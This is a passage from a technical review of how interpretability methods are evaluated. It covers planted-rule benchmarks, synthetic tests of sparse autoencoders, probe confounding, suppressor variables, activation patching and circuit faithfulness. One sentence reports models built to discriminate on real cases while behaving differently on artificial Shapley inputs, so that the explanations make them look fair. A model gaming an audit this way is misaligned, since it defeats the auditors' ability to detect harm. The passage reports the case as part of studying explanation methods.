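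Tree search, in the last row of the table, complicates the result because it does well without access to the model's internals. It takes a vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples, and in the unfaithful condition it came within 0.2 points of RelP and beat plain gradients. It has an advantage over GPT-5.1 because it is built on the correct assumption that the rule is a tree. Still, its score shows that GPT-5.1 was not using all the information in the examples, so a tool might help by directing GPT-5.1 to information it already had. The theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to the best possible predictor.

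Zhong and colleagues analyzed the tools' outputs more directly, without the language models. For the five two-valued fields in 80 car-buying models, they turned each tool's output into one score per field. They then asked whether the identity of the field, its value, or its use in the rule explained the variation in these scores.

| Method | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
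| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features weighted by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens converts activations from the middle of the network into scores for the next token. Its scores depended mostly on the field's name. For example, it might rate "brand" highly in every model, including models whose rule ignores the brand. RelP's scores depended mainly on whether the rule used the field. This is evidence that gradient methods detect something about the decision itself, and that their advantage doesn't come only from helping GPT-5.1 focus.

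Pando guarantees only a model's outputs, to within a few per cent. The experimenter knows how changing the price should affect the decision but not which heads or MLPs compute it, so the benchmark cannot check a claim about a circuit. It favours methods that give one score per input field, because an auditor needs those scores to guess the rule. For the gradient methods, GPT-5.1's prompt even includes the hint that fields with higher scores are more likely to be in the rule. Circuit tracing produced so much text that Zhong and colleagues had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens. Its poor result shows that it did not help this auditor, but it may still have described the circuits correctly.

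Claude Code, a coding agent, also had about 25 hours to improve the auditor. After 78 experiments, the auditor's accuracy was only 1 to 2 points above RelP's, a difference mostly within the margin of error. The agent tried SAE features, attention weights and other signals, but found no new source of information that helped.

### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

The SAEs in Pando came from a 2024 release, so nobody had trained them on the models with planted rules, which may explain some of their failure. Another possible explanation is that SAEs do not find a network's real features. InterpBench is of little use for testing this, because each of its networks performs a single task and has too few features. Two groups have instead generated artificial activations by adding up known feature directions.

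Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct average number active. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

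The test is harsh, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Its features are also less independent. Some tend to appear together, and some can appear only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The best SAE design detected the benchmark's features with an F1 score of about 0.88. Simple classifiers given the true labels reached 0.974, so the information needed to do better was available.

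A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best, but its success was misleading. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could explain why because they could vary the overlap between features. As they increased the overlap, the design's reconstruction improved further while its features moved away from the true ones. It was using the overlap to fit the activations more closely.

The features in these tests are known, but no network uses them, so there is no causal effect to test. The tests also favour SAEs, because every feature is a linear direction, as SAEs assume. This makes a failure informative, but a good score doesn't show that a language model's features have this form. Nobody knows how many features real models have or how much they overlap, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess at realistic settings.

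Researchers can also use planted features to test SAE benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compares 35 trained SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data with three deliberately damaged ones and an "oracle" that returns the true features exactly. If a benchmark does not score the oracle above the damaged SAEs, it does not measure how well an SAE recovers features.

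## Confounding: when an attribution follows a correlate

In simulated patient data, an experimenter can hide a confounder by deleting its column before passing the data to the estimator. A neural network has no such hidden variables, because its prompt and weights determine every activation and researchers can record them all. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the usual formal condition for ruling out hidden confounders, which is that the noise terms in the equations of a structural causal model must be independent, with no common cause left out of the model. A network that runs without random sampling has no noise terms, so it meets this condition.

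Observing activations without intervening on them can be misleading. Suppose an early head writes a value e to the residual stream, a later component copies it, so that its activation is m = e, and the model computes its output, 2e, directly from e. Across many prompts, m predicts the output perfectly but has no effect on it. Patching m reveals this because it changes m without changing e, and the output stays the same. Random assignment in a drug trial similarly breaks the link between patients' prior health and the treatment they receive.

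Confounding returns when researchers describe activations in terms of human concepts, or draw conclusions about the world outside the network. It can come from the examples used to train a probe, the pair of prompts in a patching experiment, or the network's own training data.

### Probes that read a correlated concept

Let T be the concept a probe should measure and N a correlated one, each equal to 0 or 1. One probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives 0 or 0.5 when T = 0, and 1 or 1.5 when T = 1, so a threshold of 0.75 classifies every example correctly for both probes, even though the second also responds to N.

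*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) measures how much real probes differ in this way. In one of its four main settings, T is a restaurant review's opinion of the service and N is its opinion of the food. Klein trained linear probes on the activations of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using examples in which T and N agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Klein then edited texts so that only N should have changed, and calculated each probe's sensitivity by dividing the average shift in its score by the gap in score between the two classes of T. At a sensitivity of 1, rewriting the comments on the food would move the "service" score as far as going from bad service to good.

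The table covers the Qwen probes that were trained at 90% agreement and used no information about N. Klein counted probes as equally accurate if their AUROC was statistically within 0.01 of the best. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

| Target T | Nuisance N | Equally accurate probes (of 70) | Sensitivity to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of service | Opinion of food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
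| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Negative product review | Negation ("not", "never") | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |

Accuracy did not predict which probe was least sensitive. The rank correlation between accuracy and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

The probe's training examples caused most of the problem. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative natural reviews, while negation is twice as common in negative ones. Yet at 90% agreement, the probes were more sensitive to first-person wording (median 0.12–0.17) than to negation (0.05–0.06). Balancing the examples mostly removed the systematic effect, except in the restaurant reviews, where the best Qwen probes still had sensitivities of up to 0.28. In those reviews, the activation directions for service and food overlap,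 and balancing the examples doesn't separate them.

Klein found an easy partial remedy: choosing the probe that does best on examples where T and N disagree. This lowered the sensitivity of the chosen Qwen service probe from 0.69 to 0.54. Also allowing probes from which Klein had removed the nuisance direction lowered it to 0.34 and reduced AUROC by 0.007.

A probe that responds only to the right concept may still read information the model doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probes with patching in a vision transformer trained to count objects. The network has a token for each patch of the image and a summary token from which it reads its answer. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers. Probes read the tokens of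 individual objects poorly in the middle layers, even though patching them there changed the answer. In the final layers the probes read them well, but patching them did nothing, much like the copied value m. The study covers one network and 20 pairs of images.

### Prompt pairs that change more than one thing

If the two prompts in a patching experiment differ in several ways, any of those differences could explain the patch's effect. "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" differ in city, country, local language and type of building, and a head that restores "Paris" could be carrying any of these. A third prompt, "The Louvre is in", changes the building but keeps the city. If patching in the head's activation from the Louvre prompt restores "Paris" just as well, the head is probably not carrying the identity of the tower, though it could still be carrying the country.

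Even a carefully controlled pair can change more than the experimenter intended. Huang and Chang used images containing only black shapes on a grid, and made one of each pair by deleting an object. When they moved the middle-layer token of an object present in both images from the two-object run to the one-object run, the answer changed from 1 to 2. The object was identical in the two images, but its token had already picked up something about the total, so the changed answer was not an effect of the object itself.

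Clean pairs are hard to produce from natural text. In Klein's study, two language models judged whether each edit had changed the nuisance, left the target unchanged and kept the text fluent. They accepted 93% of the gender edits, which swapped pronouns, names and gendered nouns, but only 41% of the pairs with a changed opinion of the food. Negation edits, such as changing "doesn't work" to "fails", had to pass a word-list check before going to the judges, who accepted 58%. Two language-model readers still found that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion, its strength or a fact, or had broken the text. These rates are rough because agreement between the judges was only poor to moderate.

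### Training data in which cause and correlate occur together

When the correlation is in the network's own training data, the network may actually use the correlate. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) created this situation with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. They put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in a confounded version, on half of each in a balanced version, and on none in a third version. They trained image classifiers on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the AUROC for telling dogs from cats.

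| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.79 shows that the first group of networks relied on the watermark. An attribution method that highlights the watermark in these networks correctly identifies a feature they use, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the highlighted area shows what distinguishes dogs from cats.

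That mistake is easier to make in science than with a watermark. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks trained to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. Attribution maps correctly showed that the networks relied on both cloudy areas of the lung and laterality markers, the labels that show which side of the body is which. The maps did not distinguish the genuine sign of disease from the spurious one. Researchers could tell the two apart only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for.

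Data can help distinguish a cause from its correlate when the two sometimes disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a screen for text classifiers that uses training examples in which a cue, such as a word, is present but the label usually associated with it is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than when the cue is absent, it may be relying on the cue. The screen cannot be used without such examples. If a marker and a disease coincide in all the available test data, a model that uses the marker and a model that uses the disease will make identical predictions on that data.

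### Planting an effect in the data or in the model

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two senses in which an explanation can be correct. It can identify the features responsible for the label in the data-generating process, or the features that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the application.

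A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over every possible order of the features. Computing the expected output requires filling in the features that are still unknown. The interventional version draws their values without regard to the known features, while the observational version draws them from cases that match the known features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version on causal grounds, because dropping a feature from a model is an intervention. The observational version can credit a feature that the model never receives. When Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, this version still credited the index because it correlates with features such as waist size.

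"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends interventional Shapley values for advising loan applicants and observational ones for biological discovery. In the loan experiment, the researchers trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features with both versions, and set the top features to their average values one by one. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. In the biological experiment, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. When they applied both versions to a sparse linear model, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

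The gene test plants its effect in the labels, so its reference answers describe the data rather than the model. A sparse model may drop one of the 40 genes and use a correlated gene instead, and a method that correctly reported this would receive a lower score.

Crabbé, Curth and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability*, took real covariates from four data sets, with 39 to 100 covariates each, and simulated outcomes in which some covariates changed the treatment's effect and others affected the outcome regardless of treatment. They trained estimators of individual effects and used integrated gradients to see which covariates the estimators relied on. They also varied how strongly treatment depended on who would benefit most, on who would do well anyway, or on a covariate that did not affect the outcome. As this dependence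 grew stronger, the share of importance on the covariates that changed the treatment's effect fell, and it fell most when treatment went to those who would benefit most. Crabbé and colleagues were testing the estimators, so they took the attributions as given. A low score could mean that the estimator had learned the wrong covariates, or that it had learned the right ones and integrated gradients failed to identify them.

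### The suppressor example

An input can be useful to a model even if it carries no information about the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) analyzes an example with two inputs. The target y is 1 or −1. The first input is the target plus noise, x₁ = y + η, and the second is the same noise, x₂ = η. If the noise is also 1 or −1, there are four equally likely combinations of y and η.

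| y | η | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The input x₂ alone predicts y no better than guessing, because it has a 50% chance of being 1 for either value of y. With x₁ alone, the best accuracy is 75%, because x₁ = 0 can occur with either value of y. The model x₁ − x₂ is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor, because the model uses it to remove noise from x₁.

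Attribution methods give different results for x₂. The first three rows of the next table show explanations of the output when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, and the last two summarize all four cases.

| Method | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 0 | 1 |
| Observational Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared error added by shuffling the input | 4 | 2 |
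| Covariance of the input with the output | 1 | 0 |

Only the covariance, the basis of the Pattern method, assigns zero to x₂. The observational Shapley value, which Chen and colleagues call true to the data, still gives x₂ half the credit. When the noise in the two inputs is not identical, the suppressor x₂ can even have a larger weight in magnitude than x₁. If the noise in x₁ and x₂ has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best linear model is proportional to x₁ − (cs₁/s₂)x₂. With c = 0.9 and s₁ three times s₂, the weight on x₂ is −2.7 times the weight on x₁.

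Martin and Haufe give a medical version. A patient's blood glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in their breakfast, Y is 1 if they have diabetes, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast has no influence on diabetes here, and 15% of patients have the disease. But a reading of 125 means a 96% chance of diabetes if C was 20, and less than 0.01% if C was 100, because the larger breakfast fully explains the reading. A good model must therefore lower its prediction as C rises. A doctor who saw the negative score for C might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

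Wilming and colleagues build on their 2022 experiment, in which most methods highlighted suppressors. The experiment used 8 × 8-pixel images with a class signal on the left and a distractor that overlapped part of the signal and covered an area on the right. The right half contained no information about the class. With the strongest signal, Pattern and related methods separated signal pixels from the rest almost perfectly. Pixel shuffling and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each prediction, had a median AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

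### Does a suppressor deserve importance?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that, for most purposes, a method should mark an input as important only if that input, on its own, is associated with the target. They call this necessary condition the statistical association property. They argue that a method that lacks this property can't reliably find new causes of a disease or identify what to change to prevent it. Such a method can also mislead an auditor. A hiring model might put weight on sex to remove the influence of sex from another input, and an auditor who saw that weight could mistake the correction for discrimination.

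The argument for crediting x₂ is that it affects the model's output. Changing x₂ from −1 to 1 while keeping x₁ at 0 reverses the answer, and removing x₂ reduces the best accuracy from 100% to 75%. A method that gave x₂ zero importance would miss both effects. The statistical association property also excludes inputs that matter only in combination. If the target is the product of two independent inputs that are each 1 or −1, neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. Martin and Haufe accept that measuring importance one input at a time is not enough. Their version of the Shapley value sets the other inputs by intervention in the data-generating process, which gives breakfast no importance for diabetes and can still detect combinations. Using it requires knowing the causal structure of the data.

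Much of the disagreement is about which intervention to consider. If the noise η itself changed, x₁ and x₂ would move together and the output would stay the same. If only x₂ were overwritten, x₁ would stay fixed and the output would change. Haufe and colleagues use the first kind of intervention to question whether the model "uses" the suppressor at all. Defenders of model-based attribution rely on the second, which is also how activation patching intervenes on components.

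*Null importance* (2026) frames the dispute as a question of the sense in which a feature is unimportant. In the example, x₂ affects both the model's output and its accuracy. It is associated with the target only once x₁ is known, and it has no causal effect on the target. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) states that no single score can reveal more than one type of association.

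Haufe and colleagues concede that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every input the model uses, and that no single explanation will serve every purpose. The answer key for testing an interpretability method must therefore include the suppressor if the method is meant to measure effects on a network's output, but leave it out if the method is meant to find features related to the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes a method, *PatternLocal*, to reduce the credit that suppressors receive. That reduction would look like an improvement under the second key and a fault under the first.

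### What the watermark attributions followed

Clark and colleagues used their images of cats and dogs to test whether attributions follow suppression, novelty, mere visual prominence or information about the target. They made a watermarked copy of each clean test image and applied five attribution methods to both versions. They divided the average pixel importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image.

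The ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2% to 3%, even though the accuracy results show that only the confounded networks depended on the watermark to identify the animal. A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, produced similar maps.

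A second experiment changed the brightness of whole images of animals and vehicles. The confounded networks' AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced data, which means they relied heavily on brightness. For four of the five methods, the importance of the brightness channel varied with the test image's brightness and barely depended on the training data.

These results are strong evidence that the methods, at their default settings, could not distinguish an informative watermark from an uninformative one, but weaker evidence that the attributions were wrong about the networks. A network trained on balanced data might use the watermark as a suppressor. The networks that had never seen a watermark did worse when watermarks appeared (0.85 and 0.87, against 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs too, and attributing some importance to it was justified. The study compares the watermark's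 importance with the training data. A more direct test would compare it with the watermark's exact effect, which is the change in output between the two copies of each image.

The result of one control is harder to explain by what the networks learned. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values, and trained the networks again. Accuracy stayed about the same, but for three of the five methods, adding the bright watermark now mostly lowered the importance assigned to its area. Integrated gradients, one of the three, multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's distance from a baseline. When that baseline is zero, as it commonly is, a pixel with a value near zero gets little credit however much the network depends on it.

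This failure may not extend to other methods or kinds of data. In Pando's language models, the scores from RelP and plain gradients reflected whether the planted rule used a field. Clark and colleagues tested only one standard type of image network. They also warn that benchmarks with obvious planted features, such as artificial lesions in medical scans, may make attribution methods look better than they are, because a method can find such features without detecting what the network uses.

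### Is there a counterpart to sensitivity analysis?

In tabular studies, a sensitivity analysis measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a conclusion. With the simulators that use Γ, for example, researchers can raise the hidden variable's influence on treatment until an estimated benefit could be zero. Researchers don't need such an analysis for the exact effect of a patch, since nothing in the computation is hidden, but they do need one for the concept they attach to the patch.

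For prompt pairs, the error from unintended edits has a simple bound when the outcome is a probability. Suppose a share q of the edited prompts changed something besides the intended concept. For each of these, the measured probability differs by at most 1 from what the correct edit would have given, so the error in the average effect is at most q. If an edit raises the probability of refusal by 0.5 on average and one pair in five is contaminated, the effect of the intended change lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If half the pairs are contaminated, it could be zero. The bound does not apply to logits, which have no upper limit, and it is only as good as the estimate of q. But unlike a hidden confounder in hospital records, an unintended edit can be found by reading the prompts.

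For probes, Klein's three levels of agreement between target and nuisance come closest to showing when a probe's score starts to follow the nuisance. An experimenter could raise the agreement in steps and report the level at which this happens. This works for any concept that someone has named and labeled, but Klein notes that sensitivity to unexamined nuisances remains unknown. For a correlate in the network's own training data, the same approach requires training new copies of the network at each level, as Clark and colleagues did at two levels. This is practical for small image classifiers but seldom for a large language model, and the new copies may respond to the correlate differently from the original.

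## Overlap: interventions that create unfamiliar internal states

If the unit is a prompt and the treatment is the value of one component's activation, a neural network never has overlap. It produces the same activation every time it processes the prompt, so that value has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) describes the same problem in studies of writing. If the treatment is whether a text is polite or rude, the text determines which it is, so nobody can find polite and rude copies of the same text.

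Matching one prompt with another does not solve the problem. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of covariates grows, and a prompt's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely have different hidden states at their last token, so exact matches do not exist.

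*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, mentions a "philosophic difficulty" in thinking about the outcome of a treatment that a unit could never receive. Patching removes this difficulty for a network because a researcher can write in the missing value and run the rest of the computation, much as an overlap floor gives every simulated patient some chance of each treatment. But the patched run may combine activations that never occur together on any prompt.

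### An exact effect in a state that never occurs

Suppose two components, m and b, both record the same fact about the prompt as 0 or 1, and the output is

m + k × max(0, m − b).

On every prompt m equals b, so the second term is zero and the output is m. Patching m = 1 into a run where b = 0 raises the output from 0 to 1 + k, so the effect is 1 if k = 0 and 11 if k = 10. Both numbers are exact, although the two networks give identical answers to every prompt.

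In the drug example without overlap, we could not tell from the data which of several formulas was right. Here the patch reveals k, but k contributes nothing to any ordinary output, and switching the whole prompt changes the output by only 1. An importance score of 11 for m would therefore mostly describe a reaction that no prompt triggers.

Training is unlikely to have given k a sensible value either. The term it multiplies is zero on every training example, so the network's errors provide no signal for changing k. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that people expect an importance score to reflect how a model has learned to treat features as evidence. A score that depends on k does not meet that expectation.

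Input attribution has the same weakness. Interventional Shapley values can combine known and filled-in features into inputs unlike any in the training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites models that exploit this by discriminating illegally on real cases but behaving differently on the artificial ones, so the explanation makes them look fair. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) finds similar errors when researchers measure importance by freely shuffling a feature's values, and proposes restricted alternatives.

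### When divergence is harmless and when it misleads

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call internal states "divergent" if they fall outside the distribution that a network's own inputs produce. Swapping single coordinates between two natural states can easily create divergent ones. Suppose natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie in the disc, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that almost any shape has this problem, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes.

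They also found divergence in practice with three common methods: adding the difference between two groups' average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping learned directions. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering, which adds a vector to the activations, almost surely creates states that no prompt produces. Whether this is harmful depends on how the rest of the network responds, because such a state may differ only slightly from a natural one.

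An intervention can create unusual internal values without affecting the next layer's output. For example, if that layer uses only h₁ + h₂, raising h₁ by 5 and lowering h₂ by 5 has no effect. Grant and colleagues consider such divergence from the usual values harmless to claims about the layer's output, but not to claims about its individual weights.

Their example of misleading divergence has four inputs and three hidden units:

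- unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers "A" if the units add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The intervention adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B state.

| State | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
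| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Average of the A states | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

The shift changes both answers to "A", as intended. But the first shifted state produces "A" only through unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. When they moved that state to the nearest mixture of natural A states, the answer was no longer "A", and they took this as confirmation that divergence had caused the effect. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the nearest mixture is the average of the two A states, and the network does not classify that average as A either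 (last row).

A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, "C", which depends partly on a number supplied by the context. In natural states, the network can answer "C" only if that number is above 1.25, but when unit 3 is active, the threshold drops to 0.75. An experimenter who tested the shift only in contexts below 0.75 would not notice the difference.

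Grant and colleagues' remedy applies to methods that learn which directions to swap. For each swap, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of properties, and penalise the method when the swap produces activations far from that average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the share of swaps that gave the intended answer. In a synthetic task with ten classes, divergence fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues caution that the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence and does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. The average used as the target may also be an unfamiliar state.

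### Zero, a mean or another prompt's activation

Researchers who want to know what a network does without a component have to replace it with something. Suppose the component's value, m, is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, and the network's output is (m − 2)², which is 1 in both cases.

| Replacement | New value of m | Output | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | +3 |
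| Mean over prompts | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Another prompt's activation | 1 or 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the three effects is correct for its own intervention. Zero is an arbitrary choice, because a component's activation may never be near zero in ordinary use. The mean is usually closer to the component's ordinary activations, but here m never takes that value either. McGrath and colleagues stress that replacing an activation with its average differs from averaging the effects of many natural replacements. They regard natural replacements as the most principled choice.

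Mean and other-prompt replacements also depend on which prompts supply them. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, they delete only information that varies across those prompts. If every prompt has the same grammatical form, a component that handles grammar may seem unimportant because its replacement carries the same grammatical information. This can help isolate a narrow task, but the score then measures the component's importance only for what differs between those prompts.

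*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) notes that activations from another prompt tend to keep the network closer to its normal states than zeros or means do. But an activation that is normal on its own may still conflict with the rest of the run. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two kinds of damage: deletion, which removes information the network needed, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that the network processes the prompt as if it were a different one or receives conflicting signals.

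To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement that harms the network's performance least. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constants, which cannot be below the lowest of them. They tested the method on GPT-2's attention heads and MLPs on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss with the best constant was 33% of the loss with the mean, 18% of the loss with another prompt's activation and 11% of the loss with zero. They attribute the additional loss from the other three replacements to spoofing.

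They also compared each ranking of components with one from matched prompts that differed only in the names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the best constant, 0.83 for both the mean and another prompt's activation, and 0.59 for zero. This supports their method on one task, but the best constant may still be an unfamiliar state, because they chose it for low damage without limiting how far it could lie from natural activations.

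### Context distortion and misranked circuits

Tests of a whole circuit replace every signal from outside it, so the components inside compute from altered inputs. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They investigated whether it gives the worse of two circuits a higher faithfulness score.

They compared only circuits of equal size, because a smaller circuit might do worse simply by containing less of the network. Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness, F, measures how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full network's on 100 validation prompts. The behavioural score, Q, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full network's. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, misranking means that

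Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

Four of the tasks used ordinarily trained networks with published circuits: IOI, Greater-Than (completing a year so that it is later than one in the prompt), Docstring (completing Python documentation) and Acronym. For Greater-Than, Q counts valid years instead of agreement with the full network. Another ten tasks came from InterpBench, whose small networks have known circuits.

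In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues made the candidates without a discovery method, by swapping parts of each published or known circuit for an equal number of parts from outside it. The table gives the percentage of candidate pairs that faithfulness ranked in the wrong order with each type of replacement.

| Task | Another prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 | 24.7 | 19.5 |
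| Greater-Than | 4.4 | 6.2 | 53.4 |
| Docstring | 5.6 | 12.7 | 18.6 |
| Acronym | 7.8 | 20.2 | 33.8 |

On Greater-Than, zero replacement raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and in the misranked pairs the favoured circuit's Q was on average about 26 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. On IOI, however, mean replacement misranked more pairs than zero replacement. On InterpBench, misranking rates ranged from 0.7% to 16.3% when activations were replaced with those from another prompt.

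The second experiment compared circuits that discovery methods had found. Geng and colleagues ran each of four methods up to 30 times per task with different prompts, and paired circuits from the same method. These are the results on the four tasks with ordinarily trained networks:

| Discovery method | Another prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
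| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

When the replacement activations came from other prompts, ranking by faithfulness put between 13.2% and 24.4% of circuit pairs in the wrong order, but most of these mistakes were small. On average, the circuit ranked higher had a Q between 0.9 and 2 points lower than the other circuit's. Each circuit answered 100 prompts with three sets of replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt this gap is about three to six answers out of 300. Some of these mistakes may be due only to which prompts were in the sample. Two other faithfulness scores, based on differences in logits and in probabilities, had similar misranking rates.

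To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the second experiment. The two circuits in each pair differed in Q by at least half a point, and the worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness for both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the full network's original signals outside the circuits, without changing the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used activations from other prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

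These reversals show that the context can determine which circuit ranks higher, but they are weaker evidence about how much misranking it causes in general. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, although a successful restoration also had to work on the held-out prompts. Similar restorations might also reverse some correct rankings. Geng and colleagues add that restored signals may contain information that the circuit would not compute by itself.

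The behavioural score, Q, has a related limitation because it replaces outside signals with activations from other prompts. The 53.4% on Greater-Than shows that zero replacement often gives different results from a test that uses another replacement, but not which circuit is closer to the network's mechanism. Q is more credible on InterpBench, where the known circuits scored between 97% and 100% and scores generally fell as the edits became larger.

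In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) require a circuit's output to stay close to the full network's for every replacement that a region of inputs can produce, not just for one. They certify this with software for proving properties of neural networks. The guarantee covers combinations of values that no sample would include, but they demonstrated it on the vision models that such software usually handles, not on language models.

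### Distance as a difficulty setting

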